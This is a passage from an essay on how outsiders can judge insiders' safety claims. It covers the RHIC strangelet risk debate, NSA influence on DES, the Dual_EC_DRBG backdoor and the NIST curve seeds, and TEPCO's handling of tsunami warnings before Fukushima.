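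The figure of 120 deaths comes from an upper limit on the risk, and Kent did not expect that many people to die. A limit, or bound, is the largest risk that the evidence does not rule out, and the actual risk can be anywhere below it. Kent wrote that if current theory is correct, the risk is "precisely zero", but objected to people presenting the limits as reassuring by themselves. To judge whether a limit is sufficient by itself, Kent proposed asking whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high.

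In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how the panel came to call 1 in 10,000 comfortable. If RHIC were nearly certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have been exposed to about 10,000 of them, and its chance of surviving would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon should have been exposed to only one, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or about 37%. That makes its survival poor evidence against a risk of that size.

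Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake. They concluded it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years" because their limit on the risk was equivalent to 1 in 500 million per year. But over 500 million years, an annual risk of that size gives a 63% chance of disaster.

Kent also compared the limits with official policy on other dangers. British rules on nuclear waste aimed to keep the annual risk to a small group of people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to the deaths of six billion people requires an annual risk below about 10⁻¹⁵. Counting future generations might lower this to 10⁻²².

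Álvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. That is hard to defend, since risk analysts ordinarily weigh a harm by its probability. Others objected that Kent ignored the benefits of research. Kent granted that benefits might justify some risk, but the physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible, and he said that benefits could not make it so. People at both laboratories also discussed an "asteroid test", under which any artificial risk would be acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ per year. Even by this test, the CERN limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year was slightly too high. Kent also doubted that an unavoidable risk could justify adding an avoidable one.

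*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) examined whether the limits themselves were correct. It pointed out that the panel's lunar figures fail if gold makes strangelets much more readily than iron does. The CERN limit fails if strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than about a million years, because one made at RHIC would have time to start consuming the Earth, while one made in space would decay before it reached a star. Kent also raised the possibility that a positive strangelet could start a runaway reaction inside the Sun, where gravity would overcome the repulsion. Neither group had seriously considered this danger. The strangelet would first have to reach the Sun, perhaps on a spacecraft that reused parts of a detector. Kent considered this risk small and was deliberately playing devil's advocate. The paper recommended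 assigning one team to argue for safety and another to attack its case, much as Ord later suggested for the wartime bomb project.

### What Brookhaven changed

The panel accepted much of this criticism. In its revised report of May 2000, it no longer called any limit comfortable and said it did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. It improved the lunar calculation by a factor of about ten and thanked Kent for correspondence about risk analysis. It also admitted that, under worst-case assumptions, no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" existed.

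But they did not change their conclusion. They argued that one can evade any limit by making strange enough assumptions, and that doing so does not make a disaster more likely. They thought the theoretical arguments were enough to exclude a disaster, even without evidence from the Moon or the stars. Kent replied that this position might be defensible, but it was not the argument the laboratory had originally made and publicised. That seems slightly unfair to the panel, because the original report had also said that theory excluded a catastrophe. Still, the public had heard two arguments for safety, and one of them was now much weaker.

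The remaining support was theoretical, and the CERN physicists, Dar and colleagues, had not trusted theory by itself. They found it very hard to imagine how RHIC could make a strangelet that survived, but wrote that theory could not settle the question "with the tools at our disposal". Both groups thought RHIC was safe, but each had found a serious weakness in the other's evidence.

Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report, and knew of no attempt to have it reauthorised after the report was revised. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the unrevised version. The laboratory continued to reject the fears, which its *Black Holes at RHIC?* describes as "unfounded".

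Some also doubted the reviewers' independence. Johnson quotes an interview from August 1999, before the report was finished, in which Jaffe suggested that the safety question was absurd and that the director had to take it seriously to protect the laboratory's reputation. The judge Richard Posner noted that every member of the panel either planned to take part in RHIC's research or wanted its results for their own work. Rees, who had helped answer the vacuum question in 1983, later wrote that the theorists seemed to have aimed to reassure the public rather than analyse the risk objectively. But in 1999, before the panel revised its report, the Harvard physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson called the worry "a fair concern" and judged that the two groups had answered it decisively.

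No outside body could easily force a new review. As Johnson explains, the Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, largely regulates its own research. People generally cannot sue a federal agency unless Congress has allowed it, and the law that allows injury claims provides only compensation after the harm, which would be useless if the Earth were destroyed. Walter Wagner, whose letter Wilczek had answered, sued in California and New York, but neither case led to a meaningful review of the risk.

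Brookhaven later upgraded RHIC to produce many times more collisions and began using copper and uranium as well as gold. Johnson found in 2016 that it had done so without a new safety assessment. Ten times as many collisions would raise the numerical limits on the risk tenfold. Two Brookhaven physicists had answered in 2014 that the collisions so far had caused no problems. Johnson objects that a strangelet might grow unnoticed inside the Earth for years.

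### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

The panel's reliance on theory raises the question of how far anyone should trust a very small calculated risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be mistaken, the model could omit something, or someone could have made an error in the arithmetic. The full probability is

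P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose experts calculate a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. The possibility of a flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million, to the risk. The total is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times what the experts calculated. Refining their calculation to 1 in a trillion would barely change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

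A second argument would help much more. If two arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million. The total risk in the example would fall to about 1.1 in a billion. But Kent warned that the argument from theory and the argument from the Moon or the stars are not independent, because the limits drawn from the Moon and stars also rely on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and break up.

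The assumptions behind safety arguments in this field sometimes turn out to be doubtful. According to Johnson, later work in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's statement that accelerators of the time could not make black holes.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the idea to CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) and suggests a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that its safety assessment contains an error. It treats that chance as most of the upper limit on the collider's risk. This is correct only as a worst case, in which any error would make disaster certain, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If the chance of an error were 1 in 100 and the risk of disaster given an error were 1 in 10,000, multiplying them would give 1 in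 a million, but nobody has a good way to measure the second figure.

### CERN's review of 2008

CERN also planned to collide heavy nuclei at the LHC, at higher energies than RHIC. According to Kent, Dar and colleagues thought their own limits were inadequate for those experiments and suggested further investigation. In 2003, a group commissioned by CERN studied the LHC's safety, and *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) updated that study shortly before the machine started.

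They again relied on cosmic rays, some of which collide at higher energies than the LHC can reach. They calculated how often such collisions occur on the Earth and the Sun, and on neutron stars and white dwarfs, which are extremely dense. They concluded that the collisions "cannot be dangerous" because these bodies survive. They also expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate before it reached the detector's walls.

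New evidence on strangelets had emerged since 1999. RHIC had been running for eight years, and the particles it produced agreed well with simple models of matter at high temperature. Under those models, collisions are very unlikely to produce strangelets. Because the measurements came from the right kind of collision, they addressed the third condition in Kent's list. Kent had argued that experiments testing the physics step by step could have reduced the uncertainty before RHIC ran at full power. CERN had such evidence only because Brookhaven had run RHIC without it.

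The review did less to answer Kent's objections about policy. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk in advance, and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. CERN did begin its safety work earlier than Brookhaven, about five years before the LHC started. But CERN's own safety group wrote the 2008 review, and in the summary it declared the collisions safe without giving a probability or a threshold for acceptable risk. Ellis very probably knew of the criticism, since Kent thanks him in his paper for suggesting relevant questions.

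## Suspicions about American encryption standards

Kent could criticise Brookhaven's safety case because the laboratory had published it. Critics of American encryption standards could read the standards themselves, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which helped write them, kept many of its reasons secret. The NSA protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so people suspected it of planting backdoors, hidden weaknesses that would let it read messages that others thought were safe. They were wrong about the tables in a 1970s cipher and almost certainly wrong about a set of curves from the 1990s, but apparently right about a random number generator.

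### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. Without encryption, a thief could record the message that authorised a withdrawal and replay it until the machine was empty. IBM submitted its design to the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the government agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the bureau published the specification for comment in March 1975, held two public workshops in 1976 and issued the standard, known as DES, in 1977.

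DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit secret key. It splits each 64-bit block into halves and scrambles them in 16 rounds. Each round combines one half with part of the key, passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, and uses their output to alter the other half. Each S-box replaces six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES, and a purely linear cipher would be trivial to break, so the security of DES depended on the numbers in these tables. The government published the numbers but did not explain how IBM had chosen them.

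### The unexplained tables

Many people guessed that the tables contained a "trap door", or backdoor. In 1976 a group of academics that included Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman worked backwards and found several rules that the tables obeyed, but IBM did not say what the rules were for.

Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, explained their design almost two decades later. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) revealed that by 1974 the IBM team knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it.

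The method compares two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way. DES mixes in the key k with an operation called exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The key then cancels out of the comparison:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

An attacker can therefore follow the difference between the messages as far as the S-boxes without knowing the key. An S-box's output difference is uncertain, but some are more likely than others. For one input difference to the first S-box, for example, only eight of the 16 possible output differences occur, and one of them occurs for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. The attacker can predict a path through the whole cipher by assuming the most likely outcome in every round. A pair of messages that seems to have followed this path gives clues about the key.

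IBM's rules made every such path improbable. No output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, and any difference had to spread quickly to other S-boxes. The best path that remained involved three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, with a probability of 35/8192, or about 1 in 234, each time. The attack needs the path to hold for 12 rounds, six of which involve those S-boxes, so the probability is

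(35/8192)⁶ ≈ 1/2⁴⁷

The attacker would have to persuade the owner of the key to encrypt about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages of the attacker's choosing, more than a million gigabytes of text. Coppersmith considered this infeasible.

Academics did not publish the method until about 1990. Some of its ideas appeared in a 1988 attack on the Japanese cipher FEAL, and Sean Murphy described it in 1990. Biham and Shamir then showed in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that it could break versions of DES with up to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. They later extended the attack to all 16 rounds, though IBM's design meant that this took enormous resources. Biham and Shamir mention in their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, that Coppersmith revealed IBM's earlier knowledge shortly before the book went to the publisher.

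Coppersmith was defending his own work and admitted to strong opinions about it, but this account doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The tables the government printed in 1975 resist differential cryptanalysis much better than randomly chosen tables would, and designers who didn't know the method could hardly have achieved that by luck. The tables therefore show that the analysis was done by 1975, which is better evidence than anyone has for the calculations about the atmosphere before the Trinity test.

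IBM's designers had a good answer to the public's suspicion but kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. They concluded that explaining the tables would reveal the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and that the United States would then lose an advantage over other countries.

The designers had not anticipated linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. It needs less text and does not require the attacker to choose that text. Coppersmith described a stricter rule for the tables that would have given more protection, and wrote that, as far as he could remember, IBM had not used it. The rules IBM did use still made Matsui's attack impractical.

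Coppersmith's account also can't prove that no other trap door exists. The best evidence against one is that after academics had spent two decades looking for a shortcut, the most practical attack was still to try every key, according to *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994).

### The short key

Other critics of DES had worried that an attacker could try every key. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. According to Richard Clayton of Cambridge University, Diffie and Hellman published a design in 1977 for a machine that would cost $20 million and recover one key per day. To test every key in a day, a machine must try about 830 billion per second. An intelligence agency could have paid for such a machine, which was too expensive for nearly all criminals.

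The insiders knew about this danger before the paper appeared. In 1976 NBS invited experts to a workshop on advances in computer technology and asked them to design a large machine for recovering DES keys.

According to an internal history that the NSA later declassified, the agency helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes and protect the cipher against every attack except brute force, the method of trying all the keys. But it also tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a machine that needed a day to search all the 56-bit keys would need 256 days for 64 bits and less than six minutes for 48.

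The NSA probably wanted a cipher that would keep out most attackers but not the NSA. If so, the critics disagreed with the agency about whom the standard should keep out rather than spotting an error, and more analysis could not have settled that disagreement. A 56-bit key may well have been enough for a bank worried about thieves in 1977, but it was not enough for a company worried about governments. Users had no way of knowing that the NSA had argued for an even weaker key.

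Computers then became cheaper. Wiener's 1994 report described a $1 million machine, based on mature technology, that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours on average. US officials still claimed that decrypting a single DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. To refute them, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours.

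EFF reported that the machine had tested more than 88 billion keys per second. Over 56 hours that comes to about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ keys, a quarter of all possible keys. The group was somewhat lucky, since an average search at that speed would take almost five days. The decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys".

Cryptographers were not surprised. The security writer Bruce Schneier said they had known for years that someone could build such a machine, and that the news was how cheaply EFF had done it. The outsiders had been right about the key for 21 years. In a foreword to EFF's book about the machine, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using DES for decades anyway because they had invested so much in equipment that relied on it.

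### A random number generator with a possible backdoor

Computers need unpredictable numbers to create keys. A random number generator takes a small amount of true randomness from a physical source and uses it to produce a long series of numbers. The computer sends some of these numbers openly over the internet and keeps others secret, so it must be impossible to work out the secret ones from the public ones.

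In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four random number generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. Its formula uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which some calculations are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. If someone picks the points independently at random, nobody knows how they are related, but someone who constructs them together can keep a secret number that links them. Anyone with that number and a short stretch of the generator's output can predict everything the generator will produce next.

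Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this weakness in a brief conference talk in August 2007, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They objected that NIST had printed Q as a constant without stating how it was derived. They showed that a backdoor was possible but could not show that anyone held the secret number. That November, Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the warning to a wider public. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the number, and kept the generator in the standard.

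The objection was not new to the insiders. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstruct its history from emails and drafts that NIST later released:

- October 2004: John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was, in essence, the public half of a pair whose other half was a random private key. One could also generate Q openly, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and did not allow Johnson to discuss it in public.
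- January 2005: By this time two researchers at Certicom, a cryptography company, had found the weakness, but they apparently didn't report it to the committee drafting a parallel American standard.
- 2005: Ferguson did report it to the committee. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification.
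- 2006: NIST published the NSA's points. An appendix explained how users could generate their own, but recommended that they not do so, and NIST's rules denied certification to products that did.

In slides from December 2013, NIST recalled that the backdoor "didn't seem like a real threat" when the committee discussed it. NIST called new, verifiably random points the "obvious choice" and mentioned that at least one company had already built a product with the old ones.

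Academics had given NIST other reasons to drop Dual_EC. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and in the spring of 2006 two groups showed that its output was noticeably biased, a basic defect in a random number generator.

NIST's staff didn't have the expertise to judge the NSA's work on their own. In a draft of the parallel standard, Kelsey marked a passage on Dual_EC as "the limit of my competence" and asked for someone with the right mathematical background, such as "one of the NSA guys", to check it. NIST was supposed to approve the generator on the public's behalf, but it deferred to the NSA much as the public defers to insiders, and assumed that the agency had dealt with the problem.

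In September 2013 The New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In December Reuters reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default generator in one of RSA's products. NIST withdrew its support for Dual_EC in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). According to the article, the damage was limited because experts' suspicions had kept the generator out of wide use. But Bernstein and colleagues point out that NIST's own records listed dozens of commercial software libraries that included it. The public warning in 2007 had persuaded cryptographers but had not reached many of the people who bought or configured the products.

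In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) acknowledged that NIST had many reasons to reject or change the generator, and added, "Instead, we left it in." The outside experts who reviewed the episode blamed a shortage of cryptographers at NIST and too much trust in the NSA, as Computerworld reported in *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014).

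The case against the NSA is strong but incomplete, because nobody has publicly produced the secret number. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and did not mind if everyone else chose other points. That does not explain why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing an open way of generating Q. The blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* notes that George claimed there was no "proven weakness" but never directly denied a backdoor. The NSA has classified how it chose the parameters, so outsiders cannot prove that a backdoor exists.

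### The seeds of the NIST curves

Dual_EC used elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000, and some people suspected that the NSA had rigged the curves too. The curves matter more than Dual_EC did because they protect much of the web.

The NSA had faced a similar accusation in the early 1990s over a method for digital signatures. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) recounts that supporters of RSA, a rival patented system, claimed the agency was promoting its own method because it contained a backdoor. These supporters were outsiders, but they too had an interest in the dispute.

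To make each curve, the NSA's engineers started with a 160-bit string called a seed. They put it through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, and used the result to set part of the curve's equation. Anyone can repeat this step. Because a hash function is very hard to reverse, the engineers could not have picked a weak curve first and then found a seed to match. But if the agency knew of a secret class of weak curves, it could have tried one seed after another until one produced a weak curve. The published procedure did not rule this out, because nobody outside the agency knew where the seeds came from.

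In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how such a search could have worked if the NSA had been free to choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Most specialists were not worried. Koblitz and Menezes thought it implausible that the agency had exploited a weakness that outside researchers then failed to find for more than 15 years.

The NSA never explained the seeds, and may eventually have been unable to. Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that two NSA engineers generated them, and that years later nobody could remember how. One of them, Jerry Solinas, recalled using a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not the exact words. Solinas died in 2023. That year Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered $12,288 to anyone who could work out how the seeds were generated.

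In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the company's AI model Claude had found the source of the seeds. The engineers had used an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not a joke. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing a separate program that reproduces the seeds. The seed for P-256, a widely used curve, comes from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

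This leaves very little room for a rigged choice. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Valsorda generously allows for a choice among 16 candidate curves at each second, which makes 2³⁰ possibilities. The search that Bernstein and Lange described assumed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely rules out their technique, and that 2³⁰ choices are too few to hide any backdoor that only the NSA could use. The program yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. The allowance of 16 candidates is meant to cover this.

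The insiders' account was wrong, even though it came from the person who had done the work. That is a reason for some caution about recollections in other cases, including Bethe's memories of 1942. A one-line note in 1997 giving the name of the generator and the clock readings would have let anyone check the seeds and prevented decades of suspicion.

### What an agency's silence shows

Neither IBM's designers nor the NSA would explain their choices, so an outsider could not tell from the refusals alone that IBM's tables were well chosen while the NSA's points were apparently rigged.

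How much a refusal shows depends on how often the insider refuses when nothing is wrong. Suppose that an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a standard contains a backdoor. The agency declines to explain 95% of standards that have one and 90% of those that don't. After a refusal, the chance of a backdoor is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 21%

The refusal has barely changed the estimate. But if the agency normally explained itself, and declined for only 10% of the harmless standards, the same refusal would raise the chance to about 70%. A refusal to explain is therefore much better evidence when it comes from an organisation that usually answers than from one that keeps nearly everything secret.

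Outsiders can learn more when they can test a system without the insiders' help. Anyone could calculate the cost of searching DES's 2⁵⁶ keys, and academics could attack its S-boxes themselves. Shumow and Ferguson could show that a backdoor in Dual_EC was possible, but not whether the NSA had kept the secret number needed to use it.

The insiders' response to a harmless remedy is also informative. NIST could have generated a new Q by a public method without revealing any secret, and kept the old one as an option for existing devices. The NSA's opposition to an openly generated Q was a much stronger warning than its silence about the old one. No comparable remedy existed for the DES tables. Critics might reasonably have asked IBM to replace them with numbers drawn at random in public, but that would have weakened the cipher against an attack the critics had not yet discovered.

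Institutions can also reduce the need for outsiders to guess. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that the institute hire more specialists and develop standards through open competitions where appropriate. The committee wrote that NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess that advice and "reject it when warranted".

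## The tsunami warnings before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's north-east coast, and three of its reactors melted down. Three years earlier the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated that a tsunami about that high could reach the plant. TEPCO's engineers wanted stronger defences, but their managers asked for more research. Inquiries and trials have made many of TEPCO's internal discussions public.

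### How TEPCO estimated the height of a tsunami

When TEPCO received permission to build the first reactor in 1966, Japan had no clear guideline for tsunamis. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), the designers used the highest water level recorded at the nearby port of Onahama, 3.1 metres, which came from a tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. (All heights here are above the port's reference level.) The seawater pumps that cooled the reactors stood at 4 metres, and the buildings of reactors 1 to 4 at 10 metres.

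Later estimates came from simulations. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional body, published what became the standard method:

1. For each region of the sea floor, build a "wave source model", a description of how an earthquake there moves the sea floor, and adjust it until it reproduces the largest tsunami on record.
2. Vary the position, direction and other details of the earthquake within reasonable ranges, and simulate the wave that each version sends to the plant.
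3. Design the plant for the highest of these waves.

The result is on average about twice the height of the largest historical tsunami. For Fukushima Daiichi the result was 5.7 metres, so TEPCO raised some pumps by 20 centimetres and sealed openings in the buildings.

But the method included no tsunami from the deep trench off Fukushima, because historical records showed no large earthquake there. Pessimistic numbers for everything else could not make up for that omission, as with the lithium-7 at Castle Bravo.

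### The calculation of 15.7 metres

In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published an assessment that contradicted this assumption, concluding that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Japan's Association for the Study of Failure (失敗学会) gives the estimated probability as 20% within 30 years for the whole trench, so the chance of one off Fukushima was lower. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the plant, asked TEPCO to simulate the resulting tsunami. A NISA official testified in court that TEPCO refused (The Japan Times, 2018).

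In 2006 NISA and several power companies discussed the effects of a very large tsunami. In a paper quoted in The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in ’06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012), they recognised that a 14-metre tsunami could flood the turbine buildings and disable the power equipment. That September the government issued new safety guidelines, and NISA told operators to check their existing plants against them. The checks had to cover tsunamis that were very rare but still reasonable to expect.

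TEPCO's civil engineers decided to include the 2002 assessment in their check. The assessment had no wave source model for Fukushima, so they used one for an 1896 earthquake that had caused a disastrous tsunami farther north. A contractor simulated the same earthquake in the trench off Fukushima. In spring 2008, the simulation produced water levels of up to 10.2 metres at the plant's water intake. Water can climb higher as it runs onto land, and the simulated tsunami reached 15.7 metres south of reactors 1 to 4, nearly 6 metres above the ground.

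| Year | Basis of the figure | Maximum height | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m | Used it as the design height |
| 2002 | Standard method | 5.7 m | Raised pumps and sealed openings |
| 2008 | 1896 earthquake moved to Fukushima | 10.2 m at the intake, 15.7 m on land | Asked the civil engineers' society for a study |
| 2008 | Models of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.9 m at the intake | Planned a survey and asked for a study |
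| 2009 | Standard method with newer data | 6.1 m | Adjusted the pumps |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m at the shore, 15.5 m around reactors 1 to 4 | |

### The decision to study the question further

The engineers presented the calculation on 10 June 2008 to Sakae Muto, the second in command of TEPCO's nuclear division, and Masao Yoshida, the head of their department. On 31 July they returned with possible defences. TEPCO could build an offshore breakwater, which would take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen, and add a seawall on the site. Those at the meeting also discussed whether a breakwater might reflect the wave towards neighbouring towns. Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society how to treat earthquakes in the trench, and to keep the existing design height until it answered.

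The engineers had not expected this. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) uses court records to reconstruct what they thought. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami group, testified that he "lost heart". Another engineer was fairly sure that the society would still predict a large tsunami, because nobody had technical evidence against the 2002 assessment. A third described the decision as "buying time". A manager, however, told prosecutors that he had found the 15.7-metre figure uncomfortable and thought it unrealistic to build for.

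That September a document for an internal meeting called measures against a higher tsunami "indispensable", according to Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant*. In 2009 the engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan the work, and TEPCO rejected that too. *Staff Perceptions of Tsunami Risk on the Fukushima Coast* (Okuyama, 2024) found that concern about the tsunami was lower at each higher level of the company.

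### Okamura's question in 2009

On 24 June 2009 a NISA working group reviewed TEPCO's interim report on earthquake safety at the plant. One member, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura, worked at a government research institute and had no role at TEPCO. He asked why the report did not mention the Jogan earthquake of 869, whose tsunami had devastated the coast north of Fukushima. Two months earlier Kenji Satake and colleagues had published models of that wave, based on the sediment it left on the plains around Sendai and Ishinomaki.

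According to TEPCO, its representative answered that a more recent earthquake could represent the shaking to expect at Fukushima. Okamura, who had also asked about the tsunami, replied that researchers had found its deposits much farther south. A TEPCO member also said there was no record of significant damage near Fukushima, according to minutes reported by DW. A NISA official ended the discussion by saying that tsunamis belonged in TEPCO's final report. In July NISA approved the interim report's treatment of shaking and added that companies should respond to the tsunami research as it progressed.

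TEPCO knew more about the Jogan tsunami than its answer suggested. Satake had sent the company a draft of the paper in October 2008, and that December TEPCO had used the draft's models to calculate waves of 7.8 to 8.9 metres at the water intakes of Fukushima Daiichi and a sister plant. Such waves were well above the design height and high enough to flood the cooling pumps. TEPCO gave NISA these results in August and September 2009, but did not share the figure of 15.7 metres until March 2011.

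NISA pressed TEPCO in private. According to government records that The Japan Times (2015) described, the company turned down requests in 2009 to consider concrete steps against a tsunami. One of its officials asked the NISA reviewer, "Do you think you can stop the reactors?"

### Looking at a risk and dealing with it

By 2009, TEPCO had studied the danger of a tsunami. It had run simulations, consulted experts, held meetings with senior managers and published a paper on the probability of tsunamis, and it was about to search the coast for deposits left by past tsunamis. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, part of the final report of a government inquiry, TEPCO had put the chance of a wave above the design height at roughly 1 in 10,000 per year and judged the risk to be low.

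None of this prepared the plant for a wave much above 6 metres. To deal with the danger, TEPCO had to either protect the plant against a larger wave or find good evidence that one would not come. An expert it consulted in 2008 had similarly said that it could build defences or ignore the government's assessment, but that ignoring the assessment required positive evidence.

Further research can be part of dealing with a risk, and TEPCO intended to act on whatever wave source model the society produced. But a company that waits for research also needs a deadline and some protection in the meantime. TEPCO had no public date for the final report that would cover tsunamis. Its internal plan in December 2010 allowed until about 2015, and the reactors would keep running behind the old defences while it waited.

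By 2009, the government's 2002 assessment and Satake's paper were both public. An outsider who followed the working group could also see that Okamura had asked about a tsunami but received an answer about earthquake shaking, and that the regulator had then postponed the question to a report with no date. That outsider could reasonably conclude that TEPCO might have an answer but had not given one, even to an expert on an official panel. They could not have known about the 15.7-metre estimate, and had no good grounds for predicting a disaster within two years.

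### The wave of March 2011

In early 2011 the earthquake headquarters was about to add the Jogan tsunami to its assessment. On 3 March TEPCO asked the officials in charge to make clear that researchers had not yet established where the 869 earthquake began, and to change wording that suggested such earthquakes were frequent. The Japan Times (2012) reported that a government panel softened the text, but according to the Cabinet Secretariat's report, the officials agreed to consider changes and the version eventually published did not reflect TEPCO's request. On 7 March TEPCO gave NISA its calculations, including the 15.7-metre figure.

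Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity. The peak of the tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later and flooded the ground around reactors 1 to 4 to a height of 11.5 to 15.5 metres. It destroyed the cooling pumps, most of the emergency generators and much of the wiring. Without power, the staff could not keep the reactors cool.

### TEPCO's defence

TEPCO argued that the 2008 figure was only a trial calculation. In 2011 a spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the company had assumed "severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". TEPCO also pointed out that experts disagreed about the 2002 assessment, and that the government's own disaster council had left such earthquakes out of its plans.

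Much of this is true. The government inquiry interviewed seismologists and found that they had been divided over whether this type of earthquake could happen off Fukushima. Almost none had expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along the trench. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a leading supporter of the 2002 assessment, later withdrew part of the theory behind his view because the 2011 earthquake did not fit it. TEPCO's calculation therefore came close to the actual tsunami height, but it assumed a different earthquake from the one that occurred.

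Those facts explain why TEPCO was unsure, but they don't justify leaving the plant as it was. The disaster council had set a high standard of evidence because the authorities would be legally required to plan for any earthquake it included. Many members of its expert panel had wanted to include earthquakes in places with no record of them. The owner of a nuclear plant could reasonably act on weaker evidence because the possible harm was so large.

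The borrowed wave source model was also a less serious flaw than TEPCO suggested. When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller lacked data on nitrogen, they chose pessimistic values and found that the atmosphere was still safe. TEPCO chose a pessimistic earthquake and found that its plant was not safe, then set the result aside because the assumption was pessimistic. A pessimistic estimate can't prove that a disaster will happen, but someone who rejects it needs a better one.

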